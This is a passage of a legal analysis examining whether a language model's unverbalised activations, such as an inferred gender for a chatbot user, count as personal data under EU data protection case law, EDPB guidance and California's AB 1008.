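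The law professor Korff (2014) thought the ruling was wrong. Korff argued that the analyses clearly met the Working Party's tests, because the state had based its treatment of the applicants on them, and that the court had not mentioned the Working Party's opinion. Korff worried most about profiles, which also apply general assumptions to a particular person. A company could therefore argue that customers have no more right to challenge their profiles than asylum seekers have to challenge a legal analysis.

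### An examiner's comments that were

Three years later, the CJEU adopted the three tests in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script because it said the script contained no personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and rejected his complaint without an investigation. Nowak eventually took the case to the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the CJEU for a ruling.

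The CJEU held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Nowak's exam answers met all three tests. Their content reflected his knowledge and competence, the institute had collected them to evaluate him, and their use could affect his chances of entering the profession. The court contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which is meant to produce information that does not depend on any one participant.

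The examiner's comments also met all three tests. They expressed an opinion of Nowak's performance, were meant to record it, and could affect his career. The comments could be the examiner's personal data too, since one piece of information can relate to several people. But the exam questions were not, as such, Nowak's personal data.

The Commissioner and the Irish government objected that classifying the answers and comments as personal data would give candidates rights of access and correction. The CJEU replied that these consequences could not affect the classification. If the answers and comments were not personal data, none of the law's safeguards would apply to them, including the rules on when processing is lawful.

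### Opinions and the people who hold them

The CJEU returned to opinions in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the participants about the transfer. The General Court, which sits below the CJEU, annulled that decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined the comments' content, purpose or effect before deciding that they related to the people who wrote them.

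The CJEU disagreed. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion expresses someone's thinking and so is necessarily closely linked to that person. Burton, a law firm partner, concludes in *Rethinking Personal Data* that opinions are always personal data and that no further analysis is needed. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) describes slightly narrower reasoning. The court noted that the EDPS had necessarily looked at the content, since it had found that the comments expressed the commenters' views. Because the word "or" joins the three tests, the EDPS did not also have to examine purpose and effect.

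The ruling on opinions links an opinion to the person who holds it, so it covers any views Elena types into the chatbot. It helps her little with a representation of her as female, which is not her opinion and was not formed by a human examiner or shareholder. The point about "or" helps her more, because if the content of the activations is about her, she does not also have to show that they changed the advice she received.

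### Did Nowak displace YS?

The rulings on the examiner's comments and the case officer's analysis are hard to reconcile, because both documents were written assessments of an identified person's case. Wachter and Mittelstadt consider the two rulings partly inconsistent, and note that the Advocate General in Nowak's case acknowledged the tension but declined to address it. The court also changed how it treated the rights of access and correction. In *YS* it used them to help decide what counted as personal data, but in *Nowak* it held that they could not affect the classification.

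But the CJEU did not overrule *YS*. It cited the earlier case as a contrast when explaining that exam answers and comments can be checked for accuracy. The court is also unlikely to have left *YS* in place by oversight, because three of the five judges sat in both cases, including the rapporteur, who prepares the draft ruling.

*YS* and *Nowak* are consistent if *YS* is about reasoning on a point of law and *Nowak* is about judgements of a person. An examiner's comment concerns what the candidate knows, whereas the court saw the immigration analysis as concerning how asylum law applied. This explanation is imperfect, because a finding that an applicant's story is not credible is also a judgement about that person.

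Wachter and Mittelstadt read *YS* more broadly. They compare a legal analysis to any analysis that derives new data about someone, so they take the ruling to exclude inferences made during the analysis from the definition of personal data. They read *Nowak* as appearing to bring inferences back within the definition while giving people only limited rights over them. They say neither ruling settled whether the final result of an assessment is personal data, although they find it inconceivable that it is not.

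*When data relate to us* (2025), an article from the digital rights network EDRi, describes the court's rulings as repeatedly rejecting attempts to narrow the definition of personal data. That description leaves out *YS*, a ruling that Korff, who contributed to the article, had criticised for narrowing the definition.

This disagreement makes little difference for most recorded inferences. Custers and Vrabec (2024) conclude in *Tell me something new* that inferred data are usually personal data once someone ascribes them to an identifiable individual. If Elena's company stored "probably female" next to her name, it would be hard to argue that the entry did not relate to her. The disagreement matters more for activations, because the representation of gender is also an intermediate step in computing something else.

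### Is the representation about Elena or about her words?

Custers and Vrabec illustrate the content test with a statistic. "55% of all teenagers are gamers" is not personal data, but it becomes personal data when someone applies it to John, a teenager, and concludes that he has a 55% chance of being a gamer. In Elena's case, the generalization is that most nurses are women, and the result of the content test depends on whether the model has applied it to her.

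The experiments with names and jobs did not fully settle whether the activations contain information about the writer herself. If they only reflect the female associations of the word "nurse", they contain information about her text and the language in general, and would not meet the content test.

Elena's lawyers could reply that exam answers are also text, and that the CJEU considered what they reflected about the candidate, not only their wording. The Working Party gives an even more indirect example, in which a girl draws her family as part of a psychiatric test in a custody case. Even if the drawing makes no explicit statement about her parents, it can reveal how they behave, so it can be their personal data as well as hers. Information can therefore be about someone even if extracting it requires interpretation. However, this does not show that a vector's association with the word "nurse"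 is information about the nurse.

An inference does not have to be correct to be personal data. Suppose the user is Andrea, an Italian man who works as a nurse, and the probe gives a probability of 0.97 for "female". The Working Party points out that the law gives people a right to challenge incorrect information about them, which would make no sense if only true information counted. If the model has represented Andrea as a woman, the representation is still about him, even though it is wrong.

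### Did anyone compute it to evaluate her?

The purpose test is harder for Elena to meet. An examiner writes comments to record an evaluation, but the career company asked for job advice, and nobody instructed the model to work out her gender. The company could say the representation is a by-product of a system trained to predict text.

However, the Working Party's version of the test goes beyond evaluation to include treating a person in a certain way or influencing their behaviour, and personalised career advice arguably does both. The company clearly uses Elena's message to advise her, but that purpose is difficult to connect to this particular representation because the company may not want her gender to play any part in the advice.

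The answer could depend on the product, even if the model and its activations stayed the same. If a recruiter used the model to rank applicants, the purpose would be to evaluate them. A representation of an applicant's competence, like the one Fuentes and Mueller studied, would then be much closer to an examiner's comment than a representation of gender in a career chatbot is. But the recruiter could argue that the ranking is the evaluation and the activations are only the means of producing it.

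### Does it change the advice she gets?

The effect test may be Elena's best option if the content test fails, because it does not depend on what the company intended. The taxi firm, for example, did not set out to monitor its drivers. The interest at stake also helps her, since the CJEU relied on Nowak's chances of entering a profession, and career advice may influence which jobs Elena applies for.

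She would still need evidence, beyond the probe reading, that the representation affects the advice. Suppose an auditor runs her message through the model 200 times and moves the activations to a neutral point between "female" and "male" in half of the runs. If management jobs appear in 30 of the 100 ordinary replies and 50 of the 100 altered ones, the representation probably makes the model suggest management jobs to her less often, provided the change did not disturb anything else. If the figures are 30 and 31, the test shows no clear effect.

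Existing research supports either outcome, depending on the model and the task. Steering changed the travel advice in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the names in Van Koevering and Field's study had almost no effect on the replies. To meet the effect test, the evidence therefore has to concern the model in question and a similar kind of request. A general finding that language models represent gender is not enough.

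How much evidence is enough is a legal question. The Working Party asks whether the use of data is "likely" to have an impact, and the CJEU asked whether it was "liable" to have an effect, so Elena would not have to prove that she lost a particular opportunity. She could also argue from the taxi example, where it mattered that the system allowed monitoring, whether or not the firm was doing any. On that argument, a steering experiment might be enough, because it shows that the representation can change the advice. The company's best reply is that changing the activations in an experiment doesn't show that they are likely to affect an ordinary customer.

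The test could also cover too much. Purtova warns about the broad definition partly because almost any information could pass the purpose and effect tests in increasingly "smart" environments. In a language model, nearly every activation contributes to the reply, including those that track grammar and punctuation. If any influence on the reply were enough, almost the whole computation would relate to Elena. One way to narrow the test is to focus on the Working Party's idea of different treatment. A representation of gender may cause the chatbot to treat Elena differently from a man with the same experience, but a representation of a comma normally won't. However, someone would have to know what the activations represent before deciding whether the difference matters, which brings back part of the content test.

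### The case for treating activations as reasoning

The best argument against classifying the representation as personal data relies on *YS*. Just as the legal analysis in that case was information about how an authority applied the law, the activations are information about how a model applies patterns from its training. They are steps of reasoning, like the steps someone takes to conclude that a person is obese.

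The company could also argue that its case is stronger than the Dutch government's. The legal analysis was in plain language, sat in a file about a named applicant, and could affect whether that person received asylum, yet the CJEU held that it was not personal data. It would be odd to give more protection to a few thousand unlabelled numbers behind a list of career suggestions. On this view, *Nowak* does not clearly help Elena, because the examiner's comments were written to record an evaluation.

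*YS* itself weakens this argument. The CJEU excluded the legal analysis from the definition of personal data, but not the personal data it contained, such as the applicant's gender. "Female" looks more like that kind of data than like an analysis of it. The company can answer that the applicants' gender was already recorded in the file, while the model derived Elena's. That difference could be decisive if Wachter and Mittelstadt are right that *YS* excluded inferences made during an analysis.

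The argument that an intermediate step is not personal data is less persuasive after *Nowak*. An examiner's comment is an intermediate step between the candidate's answers and the final mark, yet the CJEU treated it as personal data. The same inference can also be the conclusion of one step and the starting point of the next. The model concludes "female" from Elena's name and job, and may then use that to choose which careers to suggest.

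The court's reason for excluding legal analysis also applies poorly to an inference about gender. An asylum seeker may be unable to tell whether an official has interpreted the law correctly, but Elena knows better than anyone whether she is a woman. If access is meant to let people check information about themselves, an inference about gender is a good candidate.

Under the rulings so far, being a step towards something else does not by itself stop an inference about Elena from being personal data. The stronger objection to counting it as personal data is that the examiner wrote the comments in words for other people to read, whereas nobody at Elena's company has ever read the numbers.

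## Can numbers that nobody has read be information about a person?

Data protection authorities have already disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. A chatbot can often state when a politician was born, even though the date isn't written anywhere in the model's file. Authorities in Denmark and Hamburg concluded that such a model contains no personal data, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later refused to accept this as a general rule. This dispute is the closest precedent for activations, though not all of its arguments apply to Elena's case.

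### Why Hamburg and Denmark found no personal data in models

The most detailed argument is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. A model receives the name "Mia Müller" as fragments called tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"), and in training it learns how likely each token is to follow another. The commissioner argues that training turns text into general patterns like these and loses the references to particular people, and that anything the model writes about Mia Müller is newly generated, not retrieved from a record.

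The commissioner then compares weights with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each points to a specific person or to something that belongs to them, but a fragment like "ller" doesn't, and nor does the learned relationship between "Mü" and "ller". On this view the weights do not relate to anyone, so it doesn't matter what means somebody has to identify people.

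Researchers have nonetheless extracted personal details from models. The commissioner replies that a model can match its training text by coincidence, and that proving otherwise requires the training text, which developers rarely publish in full. Extraction attacks may also take disproportionate expertise, time and money, and some could be illegal under German law.

Under this position, only the stored model falls outside the GDPR. The commissioner accepts that the regulation applies to training on personal data and to a chatbot's input and output.

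The Danish authority had reached a similar view in guidelines from October 2023, which the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information summarises. The Danish authority considers a model to be the result of processing personal data, like a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and aggregated figures. The argument is that a model aggregates many people's data and describes none of them in particular. It does not depend on tokens or on how difficult extraction is.

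### The EDPB's test

In December 2024, the EDPB answered the Irish authority's request for a common position with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The board accepts that information from the training data, including personal data, may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. It also considers that information can relate to someone even when it is in a machine-readable code that hides the connection.

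The board therefore wants authorities to assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in that data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. "Extraction" includes deducing personal data from the model with little or no prompting. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model that only employees can use may meet this test more easily than one that anybody can download.

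Staufer's experiments suggest how an auditor could test whether a model has memorised a fact. The method gives the model a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris" along with versions that name other places. If the true version gets the best score, after an adjustment for how common each answer is, the model counts as having learned the fact. Across 200 people and 15 models, larger models had memorised more, and models generally had memorised more about people with a bigger presence on the web.

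Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, go further than the EDPB. They argue that if someone can retrieve personal data from a model, the model itself is personal data, and even downloading or sharing it is processing. They consider the format irrelevant, since JPEG, MP3 and PDF files can be personal data even though nobody can read them by looking at their stored values. They also argue that failing to locate a fact in the weights does not show that it is absent. In their example, the open model GPT-J completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After they edited the weights to change that answer, the model gave the new answer to the same sentence but the old one to a related prompt.

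The Hamburg commissioner had anticipated a comparison with encrypted files, and answered that no one can restore the whole training text from a model's weights, as someone with the key can restore an encrypted text exactly. That is correct, but data protection law also covers a single date of birth, which may remain in the weights even when nearly all of the training text has been lost.

### A vault and its key

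In *Language models with and without personal data*, published by the Swiss law firm VISCHER in July 2024, the lawyer David Rosenthal takes an intermediate position. He argues that a model contains personal data only for those who are reasonably likely to enter prompts that draw it out. He compares the model to a vault and the prompt to its key. In his view, someone who holds the vault without a key has no data protection duties over its contents, except perhaps a duty not to pass it to someone with a key. A company that uses a model only to polish its own documents has no reason to ask about politicians' birthdays, so for that company the model does not contain those birthdays as personal data. The provider of a public chatbot has to expect such questions. His argument relies on the idea that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, which the CJEU developed in cases about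 identifying people.

Rosenthal also separates what a model contains from what it makes up. GPT-4o reliably gave Donald Trump's date of birth. When he asked when the privacy campaigner Max Schrems was born, at three levels of randomness, it answered 9, 14 and 3 October 1987. He infers that the model held a month and year for Schrems but guessed the day. A program that pairs names with random birthdays could likewise produce personal data without containing any. But when he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October fairly consistently, so the result can depend on the wording of the prompt.

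One of VISCHER's points would help Elena's company a great deal. Researchers can look for information inside a model, but Rosenthal thinks a user who does not use their methods should not be judged by what those methods would reveal.

The dispute remains open. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) found that existing data protection law does not directly specify how to classify information held in a model's weights. They think that memorising personal data is processing that needs a legal justification, and that the harm becomes more serious as others gain access to the information or use it in decisions.

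### California changes the definition

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents rights over information that businesses collect about them. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in physical, digital or "abstract digital formats". Abstract digital formats include compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

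An earlier version of California's AB 1008 named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". A coalition of industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values and contain no personal data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The bill's sponsor, Bauer-Kahan, replied that a language model is effectively a form of compression, like a ZIP file. If a business used one to compress personal information and send it to a buyer, Bauer-Kahan argued, the law should treat this like sending a compressed spreadsheet. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to model weights to clear up the opponents' confusion.

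The final text lists formats in which personal information can exist, but the information must still relate to a particular consumer or household, or be reasonably linkable to them, so the text does not make every AI system personal information. If Elena lived in California, a representation of her gender might qualify under the statute's entry for characteristics of legally protected groups. It would fit less well under the entry for inferences drawn "to create a profile", because nobody set out to profile her.

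The phrase about output fits memorised facts better than unverbalised inferences, which the system has not output. Elena could reply that the statute's test is what a system is *capable* of outputting, and that a chatbot could probably guess her gender if she asked. The list of formats is also open-ended, so activations could count as a format themselves. Before the bill became law, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, warned that several of its ambiguities would probably need guidance from regulators.

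The California Attorney General (2022) concluded that people have a right to know the inferences a business generates internally and holds about them, unless an exception applies. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) address some of the practical difficulty of answering requests. They treat the effort as disproportionate if it significantly outweighs the foreseeable effect on the consumer of not answering. Their example is information that is not in a searchable or readily accessible format, that the business keeps only for legal or compliance purposes and does not use commercially, and whose omission would not materially affect the consumer. Activations are hard to search, but an inference that shapes career advice would not meet the other conditions.

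### From weights to activations

Nobody developed these positions with a user like Elena in mind. The EDPB's test protects people whose data went into training. The board notes that developers often design models to draw inferences about other people, but its test does not cover those inferences. It also holds that the GDPR applies to personal data that a controller collects while running a model, even if the model is anonymous. That covers Elena's message, as does the Hamburg commissioner's view of inputs, but the activations come between the input and the output.

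The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) similarly treat memorisation of training data as a risk of the model and inferences about users as a risk of the wider system. Their examples of data that a running system may process include prompts, uploaded documents and usage logs, but not activations.

| | A fact memorised in the weights | An unverbalised inference in the activations |
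|---|---|---|
| Whom it concerns | Someone in the training text | The user |
| Who shares the numbers | Every user of the model | Nobody; the model computes them from one user's message |
| How long they last | As long as the model file | Usually a short time, but anyone with the weights and the message can compute them again |
| How to get it out | A suitable prompt | Usually a probe |
| What it can do before anyone reads it | Little, until someone writes a relevant prompt | Change the reply |

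The Danish argument does not apply to activations. A statistical report can show that most nurses are women without being about any particular nurse. Elena's activations, however, result from applying such patterns to one person's message, so they are not an aggregate of many people's data.

Hamburg's argument is also much weaker here, because the company can link these activations to Elena through her account, whereas the commissioner objected that weights have no direct link to a specific individual. The point about fragments still applies in one respect, because a single number out of the 2,880 in an activation vector means nothing alone. But VISCHER points out that a scanned CV file also contains only data about pixels, which become readable when software puts them together.

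The link to Elena's account shows whom the activations concern but not what they contain, and the EDPB's test is hard to apply to their contents. The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, which is about whether someone can *identify* a person. When a model outputs a politician's birthday, the output reveals both the person and the fact, so the EDPB could use one test for both. Elena's company already knows who she is and only the fact is hidden, but Recital 26 does not set a standard for how easily someone must be able to read a fact about a person they have already identified.

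Elena could therefore argue that an unreadable fact about a known person is still personal data. The company could answer that the EDPB accepts in principle that a model can be anonymous if nobody can realistically get personal data out of it, and that activations should be treated the same way. Elena's reading is closer to the text of the definition, but the company's would stop the law from covering facts that nobody could ever recover.

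### When the key is a probe

Suppose the company is right that extraction matters. Elena's simplest option is to ask the chatbot what gender it takes her to be. It may refuse to answer. If it answers "female", it may have inferred this only because she asked, so the answer does not show what the activations contained when it gave her career advice. A probe avoids this problem because it can read the activations at the end of her original message.

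A probe also takes much less effort than the attacks the Hamburg commissioner describes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained theirs on 3,000 short messages and did not need the model's own training text. The auditor needs white-box access, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own computers but usually lacks if it rents a model over the internet. Probes are much less accurate on ordinary conversations than on messages that state a name and a job. If the EDPB's test applied to users, a company with an open model and messages like Elena's would struggle to show that the likelihood of extraction was insignificant. It would have a better case if the messages came from a long conversation about cafés.

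The company's best answer, which comes from VISCHER, is that it has never run a probe and has no reason to, so it should not be judged by what a probe would find. But a representation of Elena's gender differs from a file locked in a vault because it could change the advice she receives even if nobody reads it. The rule would also give companies a reason not to check their models for bias, since running a probe could create duties that a less careful competitor would avoid.

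KC and colleagues give an example of harm that does not depend on disclosure. A cancer survivor, who has a legal right not to mention the illness to insurers, tells a chatbot that they fear it will return. The chatbot later helps to fill in an insurance form. Its draft refers to regular hospital visits without mentioning cancer, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The chatbot had stored what the user said rather than making an unverbalised inference, but the example shows that a fact can harm someone through its influence on a text, even if nobody who handles the text learns the fact.

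### Does the information exist before anyone decodes it?

In a statistical sense, numbers that nobody has read can be information about a person. If a model's activations differ systematically between women and men, they do so whether or not anyone measures the difference. But this sense is too broad to settle the legal question. First names also differ systematically between women and men, yet people don't normally say that a list of customers' names contains their genders. If a document contained whatever could be inferred from it, every document would contain everything a sufficiently clever analyst could work out.

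The JPEG comparison needs care for the same reason. A published format fixes the meaning of a JPEG file, and any viewer will show practically the same picture. Activations have no published format, but training adjusted the model's later layers to compute from whatever the earlier layers produce. If moving Elena's activations along the gender direction changes the career advice, the later layers respond to that direction and would do so even if no auditor were involved. If the advice stays the same, the activations look more like the list of names, from which someone could work out gender but nobody has.

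This cannot be a general test for personal data, because a note in a filing cabinet is personal data even if nobody ever uses it. But the note is written in a language people share, so its meaning isn't in doubt. When numbers have no agreed meaning, their effect on the rest of the model is some of the best available evidence that they represent anything about Elena.

### Does a probe find an inference or make one?

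The auditor's figure of 0.97 is new, and a record of it next to Elena's name would very likely be personal data. That does not show that the activations already contained the inference. A probe could be right about Elena because the probe itself inferred her gender from traces of her words in the activations, a problem similar to the coincidental matches the Hamburg commissioner warned about.

Whether an inference comes from the model or the probe depends on how the auditor trained the probe. A probe trained on thousands of names labelled by gender could itself learn that Elena is usually a woman's name. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes only on users who stated their gender, so the probes' success with first names most likely came from the model's own associations, with the probes adding only the label "female" and a scale on which to measure it.

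Rosenthal's experiment with birthdays suggests another check. An auditor could train ten probes on different sets of conversations and run them all on Elena's message. If they all give a probability above 0.9, the result does not depend on the quirks of one probe. If they range from 0.3 to 0.97, the first figure was closer to GPT-4o's guesses at Schrems's date of birth. Ten probes could still agree because they all respond to the same obvious word, so the auditor would also need a comparison with word counts and a steering test. If the reading fails these checks, the auditor may be the first person to have inferred Elena's gender, and the duties attached to that inference would fall on the auditor before the company.

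## Is the user identifiable, and to whom?

Elena logged in, so her company knows who she is. Many people use chatbots without an account, or through a business that doesn't pass their names to the firm running the model. The CJEU has ruled that someone can be identifiable to one holder of the data but not to another, so whether an inference about these users is personal data may depend on who holds it.

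### From IP addresses to coded comments

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU applied the 1995 directive's close equivalent of Recital 26's test of the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Breyer, a German politician, objected to government websites logging their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. His address could change with each connection. The websites' operators could not tell whose it was, but his internet provider could.

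The court held that the address was personal data for the government if it had legal means of getting the provider's information. German law appeared to provide such means, since the operator of a website under attack could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider. The court excluded means that the law prohibits or that take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

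In *EDPS v SRB*, the SRB pseudonymised comments before sending them to Deloitte, replacing names with codes and keeping the database that matched the two. The EDPS considered the comments personal data for Deloitte too, because the SRB could still match them to people.

In 2025 the CJEU rejected that as a general rule. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but their status for Deloitte depended on whether Deloitte could realistically work out who had written them. The court did not have to decide whether Deloitte could, because the dispute was about the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data. The court assessed that duty from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

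Lawyers call this the relative approach. Under the absolute approach, data are personal for everyone if any third party could re-identify the person, however unlikely that is (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

### The EDPB's draft guidelines

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) adopt the relative approach. The board approved the draft on 7 July and took comments until 30 October, so the text may still change, although Sidley notes that consultation usually leaves much of a draft unchanged.

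According to the EDPB, you can identify someone without knowing their name if you can distinguish them in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For example, if many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies that person.

The EDPB also reads "means" broadly. A company has the means to re-identify people if it could easily hire someone to do it, even if it lacks the skill itself. A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone does not count as a legal prohibition. The board cautions against relying on a holder's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. That weakens VISCHER's argument that a company with no reason to look inside a model should not be judged by what it would find there, at least on the question of whether someone is identifiable.

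If the holder already knows who the person is, the EDPB considers the data not anonymous and does not apply the likelihood test. This supports Elena's view that, under Recital 26, the difficulty of decoding a fact about her is separate from the difficulty of identifying her.

The guidelines set out three criteria for anonymity. Suppose a company saves the final activation vector from each of 100,000 conversations with logged-out users for research, and deletes the transcripts and IP addresses.

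- **No Record Isolation.** The data must not contain a unique combination of values relating to one person. With 2,880 numbers in each vector, almost every record would be unique, except where users had typed exactly the same thing. The file fails.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to match a record to information about the same person elsewhere. Anyone with the model and a copy of the conversation could compute the vector again and look for it in the file, so the result depends on whether copies survive and who has them.
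- **No Inference.** Nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, depend on the data being tested, and not be available from general knowledge. A probe reading of "female" for an unknown user is not specific, but it could become so once someone links the vector to Elena.

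A company can safely treat data that meet all three criteria as anonymous. If the data fail one, the company must check whether anyone could single out an individual before deciding whether the data are personal. In this example, the company's best argument is that nobody who can get the file also has the conversations.

### What the guidelines hold on AI models

The EDPB treats an AI model as data aggregated into correlations, from which a prompt may still produce an inference about a particular person. If that inference is specific and meaningful, the model fails the third criterion. Like the board's 2024 opinion, this part of the guidelines is about the people in the original data. It does not mention activations.

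Two of the EDPB's examples come closer to Elena's case. In one, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and the bank concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. The records can remain anonymous because the applicant was never in them. In the other, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The general statement isn't personal data, but the EDPB considers the inference about Connor clearly personal, even though it rests only on a generalisation.

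The association between nursing and women in a model's weights is like the statement about green, while the representation of Elena as female is like the conclusion about Connor. When the reasoning is opaque, the board also suggests telling the two apart by removing the person's records and checking whether the inference still works. A model trained without any data about Elena would still associate nurses with women, but without her message there would be no activations to read. The comparison is useful to her but incomplete, because "Connor likes green" is already a sentence, and her company denies that unread numbers amount to one.

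### Four ways to use a chatbot

| Set-up | Who holds the activations | Who can tie them to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in account | The chatbot company | The company, through the account |
| Logged-out session | The chatbot company | The company, while it keeps a session identifier; possibly later, through an IP address or what the user typed |
| Business using a provider's interface | The model provider | The business knows the user; the provider may have only a code and the message |
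| Open model on the user's own device | The user | The user, and anyone else with access to the device |

**A logged-in account** is the simplest case. A server may process many people's messages at once, but its software has to return each reply to the right account, so the company's systems connect the activations to Elena for as long as the activations exist. An engineer looking at the numbers in the server's memory might see no name next to them, but the company would still have the means to find out whose they were.

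**In a logged-out session**, the company still sees an IP address and usually gives the browser a temporary identifier. Under *Breyer*, the address is personal data if the company has a legal means of finding out the name behind it. The EDPB's definition may make that unnecessary. In one of its examples, several websites send an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device, along with the pages visited. The advertising company doesn't know the visitors' names, but they are identifiable to it because it uses the code to recognise them and choose their adverts. A chatbot company that recognises a returning browser is in much the same position.

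Identifiability is harder to judge for a single visit. The temporary identifier distinguishes this visitor from all the others, and if a representation of gender changes the advice, the company's system also treats the visitor differently. Under the board's wording, that is probably enough to make the visitor identifiable. But Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports that some participants asked the EDPB to reconsider whether singling someone out should be enough, while others insisted that any identifier that allows targeted action on individuals is personal data. The message itself can also identify the user, if they give a full name or mention being the only midwife on a small island.

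**When a business uses a provider's interface**, each firm holds part of the information. If Elena's career company rents its model, it knows who she is but never sees the activations, while the provider computes them and may not know her name. When the provider only acts on the company's behalf, the EDPB would apply the company's perspective to both, so data that are personal for the company are also personal for the provider. The board reasons that companies could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing. Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026) finds this rule striking because *EDPS v SRB* was about data sent to a processor, although the court could not take that into account.

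Lack of access to the activations does not exempt the company from responsibility either. The EDPB cites an earlier CJEU ruling that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide the purposes and means of processing.

The result may differ if the provider also uses the messages for its own purposes, such as improving its models. The EDPB would then assess that use from the provider's perspective, as in its example of a hospital that sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. The career company could replace Elena's name with a code. This would make her harder to identify and remove one cue to her gender, but her occupation and writing style would remain.

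Elena holds the activations herself when she runs an open model on her own device. The developer who published the weights never receives them, and the EDPB sees no need to assess anonymity for someone who cannot get the data and has no meaningful connection to anyone who can. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so it imposes no duties on Elena here. This changes if the app uploads her conversations, or if the device belongs to a recruiter who uses the model to rank her CV. The recruiter then has her name and the activations on one machine and is not using them for household purposes.

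### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would write a version of the relative approach into Article 4(1). Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

The provision on later recipients is a substantial change. The EDPB reads the case law to mean that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify the person, the data are personal for the holder too. A chatbot company that kept no identifiers of its own but shared session logs with an advertising firm that could recognise the visitors would be covered now, but could fall outside the law under the Commission's text.

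That text would therefore matter most for logged-out sessions and for providers that receive coded messages. A provider acting on a business's behalf might also cite it against the EDPB's rule for processors, since its test is what each organisation can do for itself. It would make no difference to Elena's logged-in account, where the company can identify her, and little difference to a model on her own device.

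The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in their Joint Opinion 2/2026. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to a related provision letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because it would let the Commission determine the law's scope. The Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), which represent companies in eleven member states, wanted to keep both provisions and warned that removing them would undermine the aim of simplifying the rules.

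The member states sided with the data protection authorities and kept the present definition. But the position their governments adopted in the Council on 21 October 2026 adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the EDPB would supply technical and legal guidance on these techniques. Account holders would remain identified, but the additions could still affect logged-out users and providers with coded messages, though much would depend on that guidance.

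The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the work, said in July that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and Parliament can begin negotiating a final text with the Council only after that. The present definition applies to all four set-ups until a new law takes effect.

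## Is it processing if it is brief and unintended?

Even if the representation of Elena as female relates to her and her company can identify her, the company can object that the activations vanish almost at once and that nobody asked the model to work out her gender. These objections need separate answers, because a company could keep an accidental inference for years or delete a deliberate one within a second.

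### How long activations last

Most activations exist for a fraction of a second. The server uses the numbers from one layer to compute the next layer, then overwrites them. Attention is the exception, because the model has to refer back to earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. At each layer it therefore computes two more vectors from a token's activation vector *h*. Leaving out some details, these are

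k = W_K·h and v = W_V·h

where W_K and W_V are grids of fixed weights. The key *k* helps to determine how strongly the token influences later ones, and the value *v* is the information that they receive from it. The server keeps the keys and values in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token of the reply. OpenRouter's *Is implicit caching prompt retention* describes them as representing the model's intermediate activations.

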